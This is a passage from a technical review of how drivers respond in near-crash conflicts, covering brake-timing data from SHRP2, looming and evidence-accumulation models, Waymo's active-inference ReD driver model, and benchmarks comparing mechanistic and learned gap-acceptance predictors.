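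Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, looked for the same effect in real traffic. They collected records of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. Of these events, 257 came from SHRP2 and the rest from vehicle cameras in the United States and Africa. They used the deceleration record to estimate when each driver began to brake. They measured urgency from the video as the growth rate of the lead vehicle's image divided by the image's size, which is approximately 1/TTC.

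Drivers braked in 96% of the 323 usable events. Ten drivers did nothing at all, and all ten crashed. When drivers braked depended on what they saw when they last looked back at the road. In 142 events, the time to collision had fallen to about five seconds or less by then. All but one of these drivers began to brake within a second of looking back, after 0.42 seconds on average, and car drivers responded faster when the time to collision was shorter.

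In another 122 events, the driver was watching the road as the danger developed. Two-thirds of these drivers began to brake within a second after TTC fell to five seconds, 16% braked earlier and 18% braked later. The lead vehicle's brake lights explain little about when drivers braked. In 59% of events, the lights were on throughout the driver's last look at the road, and in 7% they never came on. In the remaining events, drivers often braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six seconds after.

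These are real emergencies, but the way researchers select them could distort the timing, because drivers who respond early and brake gently never enter the data. Markkula and colleagues accept that this probably has some effect, but argue that it could explain only why few drivers braked early, not why so many braked soon after the five-second point. They also used the field timings to predict average response times in four simulator experiments, where this selection cannot occur, and the predictions accounted for 73% of the variation. Four averages are a small test, but the agreement is hard to explain if the field pattern comes only from selection.

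Field records are also imprecise about the driver's response. Most SHRP2 events lack a brake-pedal signal, so researchers must infer the start of braking from the car's deceleration. Liu, Engström and Markkula point out in *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data* that existing methods of detecting brake onset rely on control signals or manual annotation, which makes them hard to apply to very large datasets.

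### What a driver can see of a closing gap

Looming offers an explanation for the effect of urgency. Its formula comes from differentiating the visual angle, $\theta \approx W/d$, of a vehicle of width $W$ at distance $d$ when the gap closes at speed $v$:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{W}{d^2}\cdot\frac{dd}{dt} = \frac{Wv}{d^2}$$

For a car 1.8 m wide and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the rate at 100 m is

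$$\frac{1.8 \times 5}{100^2} = 0.0009\ \text{rad/s}$$

At 50 m, looming is four times as high as at 100 m, 0.0036 rad/s. This is the detection limit that Svärd, Markkula and colleagues (2021), in *Computational modeling of driver pre-crash brake response, with and without off-road glances*, adopt from earlier experiments on visual perception. From looming alone, a driver therefore can't tell that the gap is closing at 100 m and can only just tell at 50 m, ten seconds before contact.

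Drivers get less warning time as closing speed rises. At 20 m/s, looming reaches the same limit at 100 m, only five seconds before contact. A driver approaching a standing queue at speed therefore gets little visual warning. Crashes into slow or stationary cars are also the type missing from the everyday German motorway recordings.

Drivers in real conflicts don't respond until well after they could first detect looming. Markkula and colleagues found that few drivers braked before the looming rate reached about 0.02 rad/s. In the 5 m/s example, the car ahead would then be 21 m away, with 4.2 seconds left before collision. Drivers might respond this late because they are worse at noticing looming when they don't expect it, or because they notice it and wait. Researchers cannot tell which from the recordings.

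### How evidence builds up to braking

A simple threshold describes the average moment of braking but not the variation around it. Drivers who look up late respond quickly and much alike, while drivers who watch the danger grow respond at very different times. Evidence accumulation accounts for both patterns. In the version used by Svärd and colleagues, the evidence for braking, $A$, changes as follows:

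$$\frac{dA}{dt} = K\,\varepsilon(t) - M - C\,A(t) + \nu(t)$$

The driver brakes when $A$ reaches 1. The input $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the looming the driver sees and the looming the driver expected. Looming is measured relative to image size, so it approximates 1/TTC. $K$ is the driver's responsiveness to that difference. $M$ is everything else that affects the driver's readiness to brake, such as the type of road, and a higher $M$ delays the response. $C$ makes old evidence fade, and $\nu$ is random noise.

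Without fading or noise, and with a constant input, evidence that starts from zero reaches the threshold after

$$t = \frac{1}{K\varepsilon - M}$$

The best-supported model for the largest dataset in the study had $K = 6.26$ and $M = 0.35$. For a driver who expected no looming, a TTC of five seconds gives $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a delay of 1.1 seconds, and a TTC of two seconds gives $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a delay of 0.36 seconds. The driver responds three times as fast with the same parameters. When the evidence is weak, $A$ rises slowly and noise has more influence on when it reaches the threshold, so response times vary more.

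Svärd and colleagues fitted several versions of this model to 13 crashes and 39 near-crashes from SHRP2. They first removed each driver's braking from the recording, so that the model's input showed the conflict as it would have developed without braking. The models reproduced the start of braking fairly well, with 74% of simulated responses within 0.6 seconds of the real one. They were less accurate on how quickly braking increased, with 37% of simulations within 4.6 m/s³ of the real rate.

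The model fit clearly better when it kept accumulating evidence during glances away from the road, at about a third of the normal rate. Drivers apparently notice some looming out of the corner of the eye. A simulator experiment described in *Computational driver behavior models for vehicle safety applications* (Svärd, 2023) supports this. Drivers braked later and missed more hazards the further their gaze was from the road.

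For the 13 crashes alone, the best model used a $K$ of 3.0 for drivers who had watched the road throughout and 18.6 for drivers who had looked away. Svärd and colleagues suggest that people who crash while looking ahead may be unresponsive to looming, perhaps because they are drowsy or expect the other car to do something else. This is plausible, but this version of the model has five free parameters for 13 events, and the difference in $K$ almost disappeared when the researchers added near-crashes.

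They also conclude, tentatively, that a model fitted to near-crashes can reproduce behaviour in crashes. If so, developers could build models of crashes from near-crashes, which are more plentiful. But every dataset in the study included the same 13 crashes, so the study did not test whether a model fitted only to near-crashes can predict crashes.

### When to start the clock

Looming does not always prompt a response. A driver may deliberately close in on a car that is slowing to leave the road, expecting it to be gone in time. If that car then stops, the driver has already seen strong looming for seconds without having a reason to brake. Markkula and colleagues noticed several late responses of this kind in their videos, including cases where a car signalled to leave the motorway but stopped in the lane.

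Engström and colleagues at Waymo time a response from the first observation that contradicts what the driver expected. Brake lights ahead count as such an observation on an empty motorway, but not on the approach to a red light, where the driver expects them. The response then depends on how fast the surprising evidence builds up. For rear-end conflicts, they measured this as the time from the first surprising evidence until looming reached 0.05 rad/s, which they call the ramp-up time.

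They applied the method to 36 SHRP2 conflicts in which the driver was unimpaired and watching the road. The fitted line was

$$\text{response time} = 0.63 + 0.47 \times \text{ramp-up time}$$

with both times in seconds. A conflict that is obvious at once gives a response time of 0.63 seconds, and one that takes two seconds to become obvious gives 1.57 seconds. The correlation was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for about 30% of the variation between drivers.

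Engström and colleagues then used the line to predict average response times in four simulator experiments with a braking lead vehicle. Each row of the table is one experiment.

| Speed of driver / lead vehicle | Time gap at start | Lead vehicle's braking | Observed response | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 48 km/h | 1.3 s | 0.60 g | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 80 / 80 km/h | 1.5 s | 0.35 g | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
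| 70 / 80 km/h | 1.5 s | 0.51 g | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 90 / 90 km/h | 2.5 s | 0.55 g | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The predictions account for 62% of the variation, although three of the four conflicts developed more slowly than any in the field data. A fixed 1.25 seconds would be close for the first experiment but almost two seconds too short for the last. Markkula and colleagues used the same four experiments, so the two results are not independent.

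The method's main weakness is that people have to judge from video what a driver would have found surprising. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, replace that judgement with a calculation. They take a learned trajectory predictor, let it forecast where a vehicle will be, and compare the forecast with what happens. The simplest measure, surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome:

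$$S(x) = -\ln P(x)$$

An outcome with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6, and one with 99% has a surprisal of 0.01. But if a car is equally likely to turn left or right, either turn scores 0.69, although neither should surprise anyone. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore propose a measure called Residual Information, which compares the outcome with the likeliest alternative:

$$h(x) = \ln\frac{\max_{x'} P(x')}{P(x)}$$

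Both turns now score zero, while the 1% outcome, against an alternative of 99%, still scores 4.6.

Bayesian surprise instead measures how much new evidence changes the forecast. It can detect a car's hard braking before the car's position has changed much. However, it also rises when evidence merely settles an open question, such as whether a car with its indicator on will change lanes. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues designed a variant, Antithesis, that counts only previously unlikely outcomes that have become more likely.

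They demonstrated the measures on two recordings from Waymo vehicles, one of a sudden cut-in and one of a car stopping abruptly during a right turn. They did not compare the scores with how surprised people were or when people braked, so this shows only that surprise can be calculated in real traffic. Engström and colleagues used surprisal as the input to an evidence accumulation model, but illustrated the model with a single simulated cut-in.

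Using a learned predictor for this purpose partly avoids the problem of rare data, because the predictor represents what a driver expects, and ordinary traffic is a sensible source for that. But the surprisal of a rare event depends on a very small probability, which routine data may barely constrain. If the predictor gives a swerve a probability of 1 in 1,000, the surprisal is 6.9. If it gives 1 in 100,000, the surprisal is 11.5, and the simulated driver would respond sooner.

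### An oncoming car at three angles

In a rear-end conflict, the driver mainly has to decide when to brake. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, studied a harder case, in which an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, 64 participants drove on the left side of the road at about 65 km/h. After about 13 uneventful minutes, an oncoming car left its lane and would have hit the participant's car 5.15 seconds later if the participant had done nothing.

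Each participant faced one of three versions. In the steep incursion, the car crossed almost to the far edge of the participant's lane, leaving room to pass on the right. In the shallow one, it stayed near the centre line, leaving room on the left. In the medium one, it ended up in the middle of the lane, heading straight for the participant.

In the steep version, 19 of 21 drivers avoided a collision, and in the shallow version 20 of 21 did. But in the medium version only 3 of 22 did, and two of those three ran off the road while steering back. Drivers had the same amount of time in all three versions, so no rule based on time-to-collision alone could have predicted these differences.

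The medium group also behaved less consistently. Many of its drivers first steered left, as if expecting the other car to return to its own lane, and then steered right. The three who escaped all steered right without braking. If the oncoming car had turned back, steering right without braking would probably have caused a collision, and several of the drivers who crashed would have escaped. Johnson and colleagues therefore warn against calling the unsuccessful manoeuvres irrational, a label some earlier researchers had used.

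They attribute the results to whether the driver had a dependable way out. For each moment, they calculated every position the driver could reach within the next four seconds by braking, accelerating or steering, and removed those the other car could also reach. A safe area eventually opened up in the steep and shallow versions, but never did in the medium example they present. *The Field of Safe Motion*, by Johnson, Engström and Victor, develops this calculation into a general safety measure.

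The result depends on the researchers' assumption that the other car could steer back towards its own lane but not further across the participant's. Without that assumption, the way out in the shallow version usually opens much later. The explanation therefore works only if drivers assumed the same, but the experiment did not measure their beliefs. Schumann and colleagues have since used these data to test a mechanistic model in which uncertainty about what the other car will do affects the driver's choices.

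Response times again depended on how the conflict developed. Drivers typically began to brake or steer 3.5 to 4 seconds after the oncoming car started to drift. In an earlier experiment, where the oncoming car pulled out from a standstill and reached full speed at once, drivers who swerved in the same direction as that car did so after 1.41 seconds on average. In the Leeds study, drivers released the accelerator at about the same time in all three versions, but they braked or steered sooner in the shallow version than in the steep one.

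An experiment like this allows comparisons that field records can't, because the researchers change only the other car's path. It also avoids a weakness of several earlier studies, which exposed each driver to repeated emergencies. In one of those studies, drivers crashed markedly more often the first time than in the next seven. But participants in this experiment knew they could not be hurt, and the basic simulator did not move and showed the road on a monitor. Johnson and colleagues expect the differences between versions to carry over to real roads better than the exact figures, which seems reasonable given gaps as wide as 19 of 21 against 3 of 22.

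### A separate regime or an extension of ordinary driving

Findings on when drivers brake favour treating near-crash responses as an extension of ordinary driving. A single accumulation process can produce both slow, variable responses to weak evidence and fast, uniform responses to strong evidence, so there is no need for a separate emergency mechanism. The same kind of model also describes decisions made outside emergencies. In *Knowing When to Move*, van Waveren (2026) fitted it to data from 36 people in a laboratory and 175 online, who watched short videos and decided whether to drive through a narrow passage or wait for an oncoming car. The model captured their choices and response times, but its parameters were specific to that task. The study therefore supports a shared form of decision-making but not shared parameter values.

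The way drivers press the brake may also come from everyday habits. Markkula and colleagues found that drivers increased their braking faster when the time to collision was shorter at the start of braking. They suggest that drivers brake in small steps, each matched to the looming they did not expect. One step usually removes the looming in ordinary traffic, but in an emergency the looming continues, so the driver keeps adding steps, which together look like one hard application of the brake.

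Other findings are harder to explain. Drivers in near-crashes began to brake at a shorter time to collision (TTC) than is typical in routine driving. An accumulation model can reproduce this delay only if the driver's expectations make it less responsive. In routine driving, people also seem to take their own speed into account when deciding to brake. In the emergencies recorded in the field, however, a measure that included speed predicted the start of braking less well than looming alone, which Markkula and colleagues take as a tentative sign that drivers under pressure ignore their speed. In the crashes, maximum braking hardly depended on urgency, perhaps because drivers had reached the limit of what they or their vehicles could do, which cannot be estimated from gentle braking.

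The case for continuity is weakest for steering. Ordinary driving rarely requires anyone to choose a side on which to pass an oncoming car, and experiments have not produced a general rule for how people choose. When a car crosses from the side, drivers are more likely to brake without steering if they have more time, but in rear-end conflicts they prefer braking to steering when time is short.

Emergencies therefore seem partly like routine driving, and theory has most to offer when the resemblance is partial. But recordings of ordinary driving are unlikely to show how people respond to a severe surprise or choose an escape route. A stricter test of continuity would be to fit an accumulation model to ordinary braking alone and then predict when the drivers in the SHRP2 crashes began to brake. Neither Markkula and colleagues nor Svärd and colleagues did this, because both fitted their models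 to the emergencies themselves.

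## One mechanistic model tested on three kinds of conflict

Schumann and colleagues first posted their model of collision avoidance in June 2025. They adjusted its parameters by hand until it behaved like people when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car drifts into the lane. They then tested it, with the same parameters, on a third conflict, in which a car fails to give way at an intersection. Most mechanistic models cover only one type of conflict, so this is the strongest test so far of whether one set of mechanisms works across several.

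Four of the seven authors work at Waymo and the other three at Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) reports that *Nature Communications* has since published the study, and that it uses the model, which it calls ReD (Reference Driver), to assess how well its own vehicles avoid crashes. Two other commercial models, from BMW and cogniBIT, reportedly also brake and steer like people throughout a conflict, but too little about them is public to compare them properly.

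### Choosing plans by preference and information

The model applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to keep surprise low over time. For a driver, the unsurprising outcomes are also the preferred ones, such as moving at the intended speed, staying in lane and not hitting anything. The simulated driver compares plans, each a sequence of pedal and steering actions for the next few seconds, and picks the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy:

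$$G(\pi) = -(\text{pragmatic value of } \pi) - (\text{epistemic value of } \pi)$$

A plan has high pragmatic value when its likely outcomes match the driver's preferences. It has high epistemic value when it is expected to provide useful information, as when a driver moves out a little to see past a parked lorry.

The preferences take the form of numerical penalties. For acceleration or braking of $a$ m/s², the penalty at each time step is

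$$\frac{a^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 50\,a^2$$

The penalty is therefore 200 for gentle braking at 2 m/s² and 1,800 for hard braking at 6 m/s². Driving on a lane boundary or in the oncoming lane has a penalty of 1,000. A collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s has a penalty of 10,000 at the moment of impact and again at every later step of the plan, and faster impacts have larger penalties. Other things being equal, swerving out of the lane has a lower penalty than braking once the braking would have to exceed about 4.5 m/s². The choice between braking and swerving follows from these penalties, not from an explicit rule in the model.

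Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023) built the parent model for routine driving in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*. It reproduced how people pass an object that blocks their view and how they divide their attention between the road and another task. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) had already looked for a single principle behind many driving situations. In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, they simulated a driver who keeps perceived risk below a threshold, and the results agreed with published findings on seven mostly routine situations, including curves, car-following and overtaking. Schumann and colleagues note that the parent model would respond too quickly in an emergency, and they had to add several mechanisms before it behaved like a person in danger.

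### What happens in one time step

The model runs in steps of 0.2 seconds. Suppose the simulated driver is travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car brakes hard.

The simulated driver infers distance and speed from the size of the car's image and from looming. The model allows for errors in these cues, so the estimates become less certain as the distance grows. The model also treats looming below 0.00215 radians per second as zero. For a car 1.72 m wide, looming passes that limit at a closing speed of about 2.5 m/s when the car is 45 m ahead, but at only 0.3 m/s when it is 15 m ahead. A driver who follows at a greater distance therefore notices the braking later, after 0.6 seconds in this example.

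Next, the model predicts what the other car will do. It holds 75 samples of the car's possible state and projects each one six seconds ahead, with random changes in acceleration and steering. It gives more weight to futures in which the other car obeys the rules, for instance by staying in its lane. If the projections followed physics alone, some would show the other car swerving across the road in almost any encounter, and the simulated driver would keep taking evasive action needlessly. Once a car has broken a rule, the model no longer reduces the weight of futures in which it keeps breaking that rule.

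The model then checks the current plan against these predictions. The surprise $\epsilon_t$ is the difference between the best possible preference score and the score that the current plan is likely to achieve. It adds up from step to step:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda\,\epsilon_t$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how quickly surprise accumulates. While the total $E_t$ stays below 1, the simulated driver keeps the plan and extends it by one step. When the total reaches 1, the driver looks for a completely new plan and the total returns to zero. Reaching 1 takes two seconds if each step adds 0.1, and 0.6 seconds if each step adds 0.4, as in this example. The accumulation models of braking described earlier use the same principle, but their threshold triggers the brake, while this one triggers a search that may end in braking, swerving or both.

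The model draws 100 candidate plans, keeps the ten best, draws 100 more that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds. This search may well miss the best plan. Schumann and colleagues limited it deliberately to represent the limits of human planning under time pressure.

Finally, the driver takes 0.2 seconds to move their foot from one pedal to the other. With perception and accumulation included, the car starts to slow 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.4 seconds after the car ahead does.

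### The two conflicts used for tuning

For the conflict with a braking lead car, Schumann and colleagues ran 896 simulations, 32 for each combination of four speeds and seven time gaps. The simulated drivers responded later when the gap was longer, closely following the trend line from a meta-analysis of human experiments. They also braked harder when the time to collision at the start of braking was shorter, as Markkula and colleagues found in field recordings.

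These comparisons are fairly loose because they test the model against trend lines, not against people in the same situations. At gaps below 1.5 seconds, the simulated drivers' response times stayed at about one second, and at a gap of half a second some of them crashed, but the published experiments don't cover gaps that short. The simulated drivers mostly braked at low speeds and swerved at high ones. Earlier research broadly supports that pattern, but nobody has measured it in enough detail to check the model's figures.

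The oncoming-car test is more direct. Schumann and colleagues rebuilt the three incursions from the Leeds experiment by Johnson and colleagues, mirrored for right-hand traffic, and simulated each one 64 times. In the original experiment, 21 or 22 people faced each incursion. In the medium incursion, where the car heads straight for the driver, 19 of 22 people (86%) failed to avoid a collision, compared with 82.3% of simulated drivers. In the shallow incursion, one of 21 people (5%) failed to avoid a collision, compared with 6.3% of simulated drivers. Most people and most simulated drivers escaped towards the opposite lane in the steep incursion and towards the shoulder in the shallow one.

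In one simulated crash in the medium incursion, the model first planned to brake hard and turn slightly towards the shoulder, because it still predicted that the oncoming car would probably return to its own lane. In three more searches over the next 1.4 seconds, it found nothing much better than continued braking, and the cars collided. Many of the people in Leeds also steered towards the shoulder first. This similarity is better evidence for the mechanism than the matching collision rate, which a model could reach in many other ways.

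The model matched steering times less well. People steered sooner in the shallow incursion than in the steep one, but the model did not reproduce this trend, and in the shallow version it typically steered at least half a second later than they did. Schumann and colleagues suggest that many participants in the steep version mainly braked and steered only at the end, whereas the simulated drivers relied more on steering. They leave open the reason for this difference.

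The agreement on these two conflicts is only moderately informative, because the researchers set 13 parameters by hand to achieve it. They were trying to match a few collision rates and median response times, plus two trend lines, which together amount to not many more than 13 numbers.

### The intersection left out of the tuning

The third conflict comes from a driving-simulator experiment by Ziraldo and colleagues in Guelph, Canada. Participants approached an intersection on a green light. A car from the right then turned into their lane on a red light, which is legal there only if the turning driver gives way. The road had a parallel lane to the left, so participants could swerve as well as brake.

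In one version, the car waited at the stop line and pulled out when the participant was about four seconds away. In the other, it crossed the line without stopping when the participant was about 1.5 seconds from the intersection. The 52 participants each went through three such conflicts, but their responses changed as they came to anticipate the danger. Schumann and colleagues therefore used only each person's first response, which left 26 people per version. They ran the model 96 times on each version.

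With its parameters unchanged, the model reproduced the main results. Most people and most simulated drivers avoided the car that had been waiting. Both groups responded faster to the car that never stopped, but often hit it. The median response times of people and the model generally differed by no more than 0.2 seconds.

The response times are the most impressive result, because a model with a fixed reaction time could not have matched people in both versions, and nobody had adjusted this model to either. The collision rates are a weaker test, because 26 people give only a rough estimate. If half of them crash, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. The simulated drivers crashed slightly less often than people when the car never stopped, perhaps because about a tenth of the participants in that version collided without reacting at all. Schumann and colleagues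 suspect that these participants were distracted, and their model does not include distraction.

Ziraldo and colleagues published their experiment in 2020, so its findings were available throughout the model's development and this was not a forecast of unknown results. However, Schumann and colleagues also varied the parameters one at a time, and the values they had chosen for the first two conflicts worked about as well for the intersection. That would be unlikely if the mechanisms applied only to the conflicts used for tuning.

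### What breaks when a component is missing

Schumann and colleagues then built seven simpler versions of the model, each without one of its mechanisms. The table summarises the effect of each removal and combines the two versions that simplify looming.

| Removed | Braking lead car | Oncoming car | Turning car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Responses much too early | Responses much too early; most shallow incursions end in a collision | No collisions with the car that never stops |
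| Random variation in predictions | Responses slightly later | No collisions | No collisions |
| Expectation of rule-following | Responses slightly later | Fewer collisions in the medium version, more in the shallow one | Almost no collisions |
| Looming, or only its threshold | Responses too early at long gaps | Little change | Little change |
| Pedal delay | Braking about 0.2 s earlier | Braking about 0.2 s earlier | Braking about 0.2 s earlier |
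| Epistemic value | Response times change | No significant change | No significant change |

Several of the simpler versions avoid crashes that people have. Without random variation, the model makes a single forecast of the oncoming car's path. The simulated driver treats that forecast as certain, finds a way out early and swerves towards the opposite lane. The swerve works because the computer-controlled car in this test always completes its move into the driver's lane. People hesitate because, when they have to choose, the car might still turn back into its own lane.

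Expecting other drivers to follow the rules similarly delays responses at the intersection. A driver with a green light normally assumes that a car approaching from the side will stop. A simulated driver without that assumption reacts sooner and almost never crashes, but it would be a nuisance in ordinary traffic because it would have to prepare for every car to do anything physically possible. In the oncoming-car test, removing the expectation slightly delayed responses instead. Many of the predicted paths then had the oncoming car leaving the road before it became a danger, so surprise built up more slowly.

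Without accumulation, the simulated driver makes a new plan at every step and responds as soon as anything changes. This leads to more crashes in the shallow incursion, because the driver brakes before it is clear which side will have room, and stops in the lane. By the time the oncoming car's path is clear, the stationary car can't move sideways out of its way. With accumulation, the driver responds later and is still moving at that point, so it can steer out of the way.

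A version of the model that crashes less often is therefore not a better model of people. Using it as a benchmark for automated vehicles would hold them to a standard that attentive human drivers don't meet.

The table also shows that removing epistemic value made almost no difference, although epistemic value distinguishes active inference from more conventional methods of planning under uncertainty. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the model could do without it here and would then resemble an established control method from robotics. They keep it because it matters when something blocks the driver's view, and because a driver could in principle honk or flash the headlights to learn what the other driver intends. The three tests support accumulation, uncertain predictions and an expectation of rule-following, but provide almost no evidence for the information-seeking part of active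 inference.

Some of the simpler versions might work if their remaining parameters were retuned. For example, adding a fixed delay could make the version without accumulation respond later, but the delay would be the same in urgent and mild conflicts.

### Crashes from limited planning

The simulated drivers crash partly because of uncertainty, but also because they evaluate too few plans. When Schumann and colleagues let the model evaluate ten times as many, the collision rate in the medium incursion fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. With 64 runs, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate in the shallow incursion also fell, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but that is a difference of only about two runs.

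Schumann and colleagues conclude that limited planning is crucial for reproducing human failures, and that the remaining crashes come from uncertainty and from expecting others to follow the rules. This is true of the model, but it is less certain that it is true of people. The number of plans per round, 100, was tuned by hand rather than based on a measurement of how many options a driver considers. Smaller changes to it did not clearly change how well the model matched the human data, so those data hardly constrain it. The search method also comes from engineering, and its mistakes may differ from people's. In one simulation of the braking lead car, the simulated driver swerved successfully and then stayed between two lanes for several seconds with a free road ahead.

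Other parameters matter much more. A moderate change in the accumulation rate $\lambda$ can shift response times a great deal, and small changes to the collision penalty make the model match human behavior substantially less well. A slightly higher $\lambda$ made response times more accurate for the oncoming car and the intersection but made collision outcomes less accurate, so no single value is best for both.

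### How far the result extends

The model kept the same parameters at the intersection, but Schumann and colleagues programmed the traffic rules separately for each scenario, such as keeping to a lane on the open road and giving way at the intersection. This is the most serious objection to the claim that the model generalises, because without the expectation of rule-following at the intersection, the simulated drivers avoided nearly all the crashes that people had. However, the rule there comes from traffic law and not from the experiment's results, and any driver in Canada would know it. Schumann and colleagues also say that a general version is feasible, and that they left it out to save computing time. Until someone builds one, a person must decide which rules apply to each new type of conflict.

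In all three conflicts, the only other vehicle follows a preset path, and the model's predictions are based on the assumption that this vehicle will not react to the simulated driver. Real drivers often do react. An oncoming driver may notice the drift and correct it, and at a junction without signals, whether one driver gives way depends on what the other does. The tests therefore don't cover negotiation between road users, which Markkula named as a subtlety that learned models might not capture.

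The simulated drivers' response times also varied less than people's, in both the incursions and the intersection. Every simulation used the same parameters, so the model in effect represents the same driver every time. Varying the parameters or adding noise to the accumulation would probably widen the spread. The narrow spread matters little if the model is used as a benchmark for a typical attentive driver. It is a bigger problem for simulated traffic, because the slowest and most distracted drivers probably have more than their share of crashes.

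The model also has no realistic limit on how well a driver detects a pedestrian stepping out from the side, because looming applies to objects straight ahead. It leaves out darkness, fog and glare as well. The two driving-simulator experiments took place in Britain and Canada, and Schumann and colleagues warn that habits and rules differ elsewhere. For example, turning right on a red light is common in North America but not in Europe.

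Waymo makes broader claims than these tests support. It describes ReD as a general model that could evaluate thousands of scenarios automatically and show how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. The company may have unpublished evidence for this. It also calls the model a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver", but the published version imitates typical participants in experiments, most of whom crashed in the medium incursion. Imitating them accurately doesn't establish whether they are careful and competent enough to serve as a safety standard. Outside researchers can examine the model because the code is free for non-commercial use.

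The three tests also provide little evidence about whether a learned model would do worse. Schumann and colleagues tested only one, a trajectory predictor called ADAPT, and only on the oncoming-car conflict. It matched human behavior poorly, which they attribute to simplistic training objectives and a shortage of critical scenes in the training data. But ADAPT had no equivalent of the hand-tuning that fitted their own model to that conflict. It would be fairer to adjust a learned model to the braking and oncoming-car data and then test both models on the intersection.

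## Direct comparisons, and where mechanistic models fail

Few experiments have tested a mechanistic model and a learned one on the same task. The most direct comparison so far concerns a common decision, whether to pull out in front of an approaching car. Another study tested the two driver models in UN Regulation 157 on real near-crashes. In both studies, the mechanistic models showed weaknesses of their own.

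### Predicting who will take a gap

A driver waiting at a roundabout can enter in front of an approaching car or let it pass. Traffic researchers call this decision gap acceptance, and they usually measure the gap as the time until the approaching car reaches the point where the two paths meet. Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2022) built a benchmark around such decisions in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*. They trained each model on 80% of the recorded cases and tested it on the other 20%. The test cases were either a random sample or the most surprising decisions, in which a driver took a very small gap or turned down a very large one.

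All six models in the benchmark learned from data. Two were the trajectory predictors Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, and the other four predicted only whether the driver would go. The simplest, logistic regression, turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. It had the best AUC, a measure of how well a model separates drivers who go from drivers who wait, in 18 of 32 comparisons. The datasets were small, which favours simple models.

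Another score measures how often a prediction would spare an automated vehicle needless braking. A vehicle with right of way that has reached the last moment at which it can still brake safely should do so unless the waiting driver is almost certain to stay put. The benchmark therefore sets the threshold for braking low enough that the vehicle would brake for every driver who pulled out, then counts how many of the drivers who waited would not have made it brake. On the surprising decisions, no model did substantially better than random guessing. The score is harsh because one driver who pulls out against all expectation lowers the threshold for everyone. It also depends on few cases, since only 33 drivers in the roundabout data pulled out that late.

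### How the Commotions model works

The benchmark left out evidence accumulation models because they took too long to fit. A year later, *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) adapted a mechanistic model called Commotions for the same kind of test. Markkula's group had built Commotions to explain how two road users settle who goes first.

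In one example, a simulated driver is waiting to cross a road while another car approaches with right of way. At each time step, the driver estimates the other car's position from noisy observations. It then considers a few possible accelerations, each combined with a plan to go first or second, and works out collision-free paths for both cars. The model scores each pair of paths, penalizing harsh acceleration or braking, lost time and broken traffic rules.

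The simulated driver also scores each pair from the other driver's point of view, and assumes that the other driver will probably do what suits them best. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning theory of mind. For example, going first might save the waiting driver four seconds, but only if the approaching driver slows down. If slowing down would score badly for the approaching driver, the model treats it as unlikely and gives the plan little weight. The weighted scores accumulate over time, and the simulated driver changes its action only when an alternative has become clearly better.

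The noise can make each run end differently. If the waiting car goes first in 70 of 100 runs, the model predicts a 70% chance that the real driver will take the gap.

To use Commotions for prediction, Schumann and colleagues made the program about 10,000 times faster. They also had to simplify the scenes, because the model can represent only two straight roads that cross at right angles. For a roundabout, they measured each car's distance along its likely path to the point where the two paths meet, and treated both paths as straight.

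### Commotions against Trajectron++ and logistic regression

The comparison used drone recordings of German roundabouts and data from two driving-simulator experiments, one on left turns and one on crossing a junction. For each of the three datasets, the researchers made ten random splits and one "critical" split. According to the published version by Schumann and colleagues, the critical split holds out the 20% of cases with the smallest accepted and the largest rejected gaps.

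On random splits of the roundabout data, Commotions had an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.08 m, compared with 1.43 m for Trajectron++ and 1.33 m for logistic regression. The table covers all 11 combinations of dataset and measure, and only statistically significant differences count as better or worse.

| Rival model | Split | Commotions better | No clear difference | Commotions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
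| Trajectron++ | Random | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Trajectron++ | Critical | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | Random | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | Critical | 8 | 3 | 0 |

If cognitive theory helped most in rare cases, Commotions should have done better against Trajectron++ on the critical split than on the random ones. Instead, it won no comparisons there and still lost two, both among the six that measured yes-or-no predictions on the roundabout and left-turn data. One critical split per dataset may be too few to detect a modest advantage.

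Commotions clearly outperformed logistic regression on the critical split. Schumann and colleagues take this as a sign that cognitive theory makes a model more reliable in unusual cases. But Trajectron++ contains no cognitive theory and held up at least as well, so a model can improve on logistic regression without it.

The lower displacement error is also weaker evidence for Commotions than it looks, because the paths used to calculate it come from two copies of Trajectron++, one trained on drivers who took the gap and the other on drivers who waited. Commotions supplies the probability that the driver will go and the likely time, which determine the mix of paths. In effect, a combination of the two models beat Trajectron++ alone. When logistic regression's predictions were converted to paths in the same way, they also beat Trajectron++ on the roundabout data, by 0.10 m. So roughly 0.10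 m of Commotions' 0.35 m lead may have nothing to do with cognitive theory. Schumann and colleagues suggest that Commotions' forecast of when the driver will go helps to filter out implausible paths.

### How fair the comparison was

Every model received data on only two vehicles at only two moments, because Commotions can't use more. Trajectron++ can normally use a longer history and the movements of other road users, so this limit probably reduced its performance.

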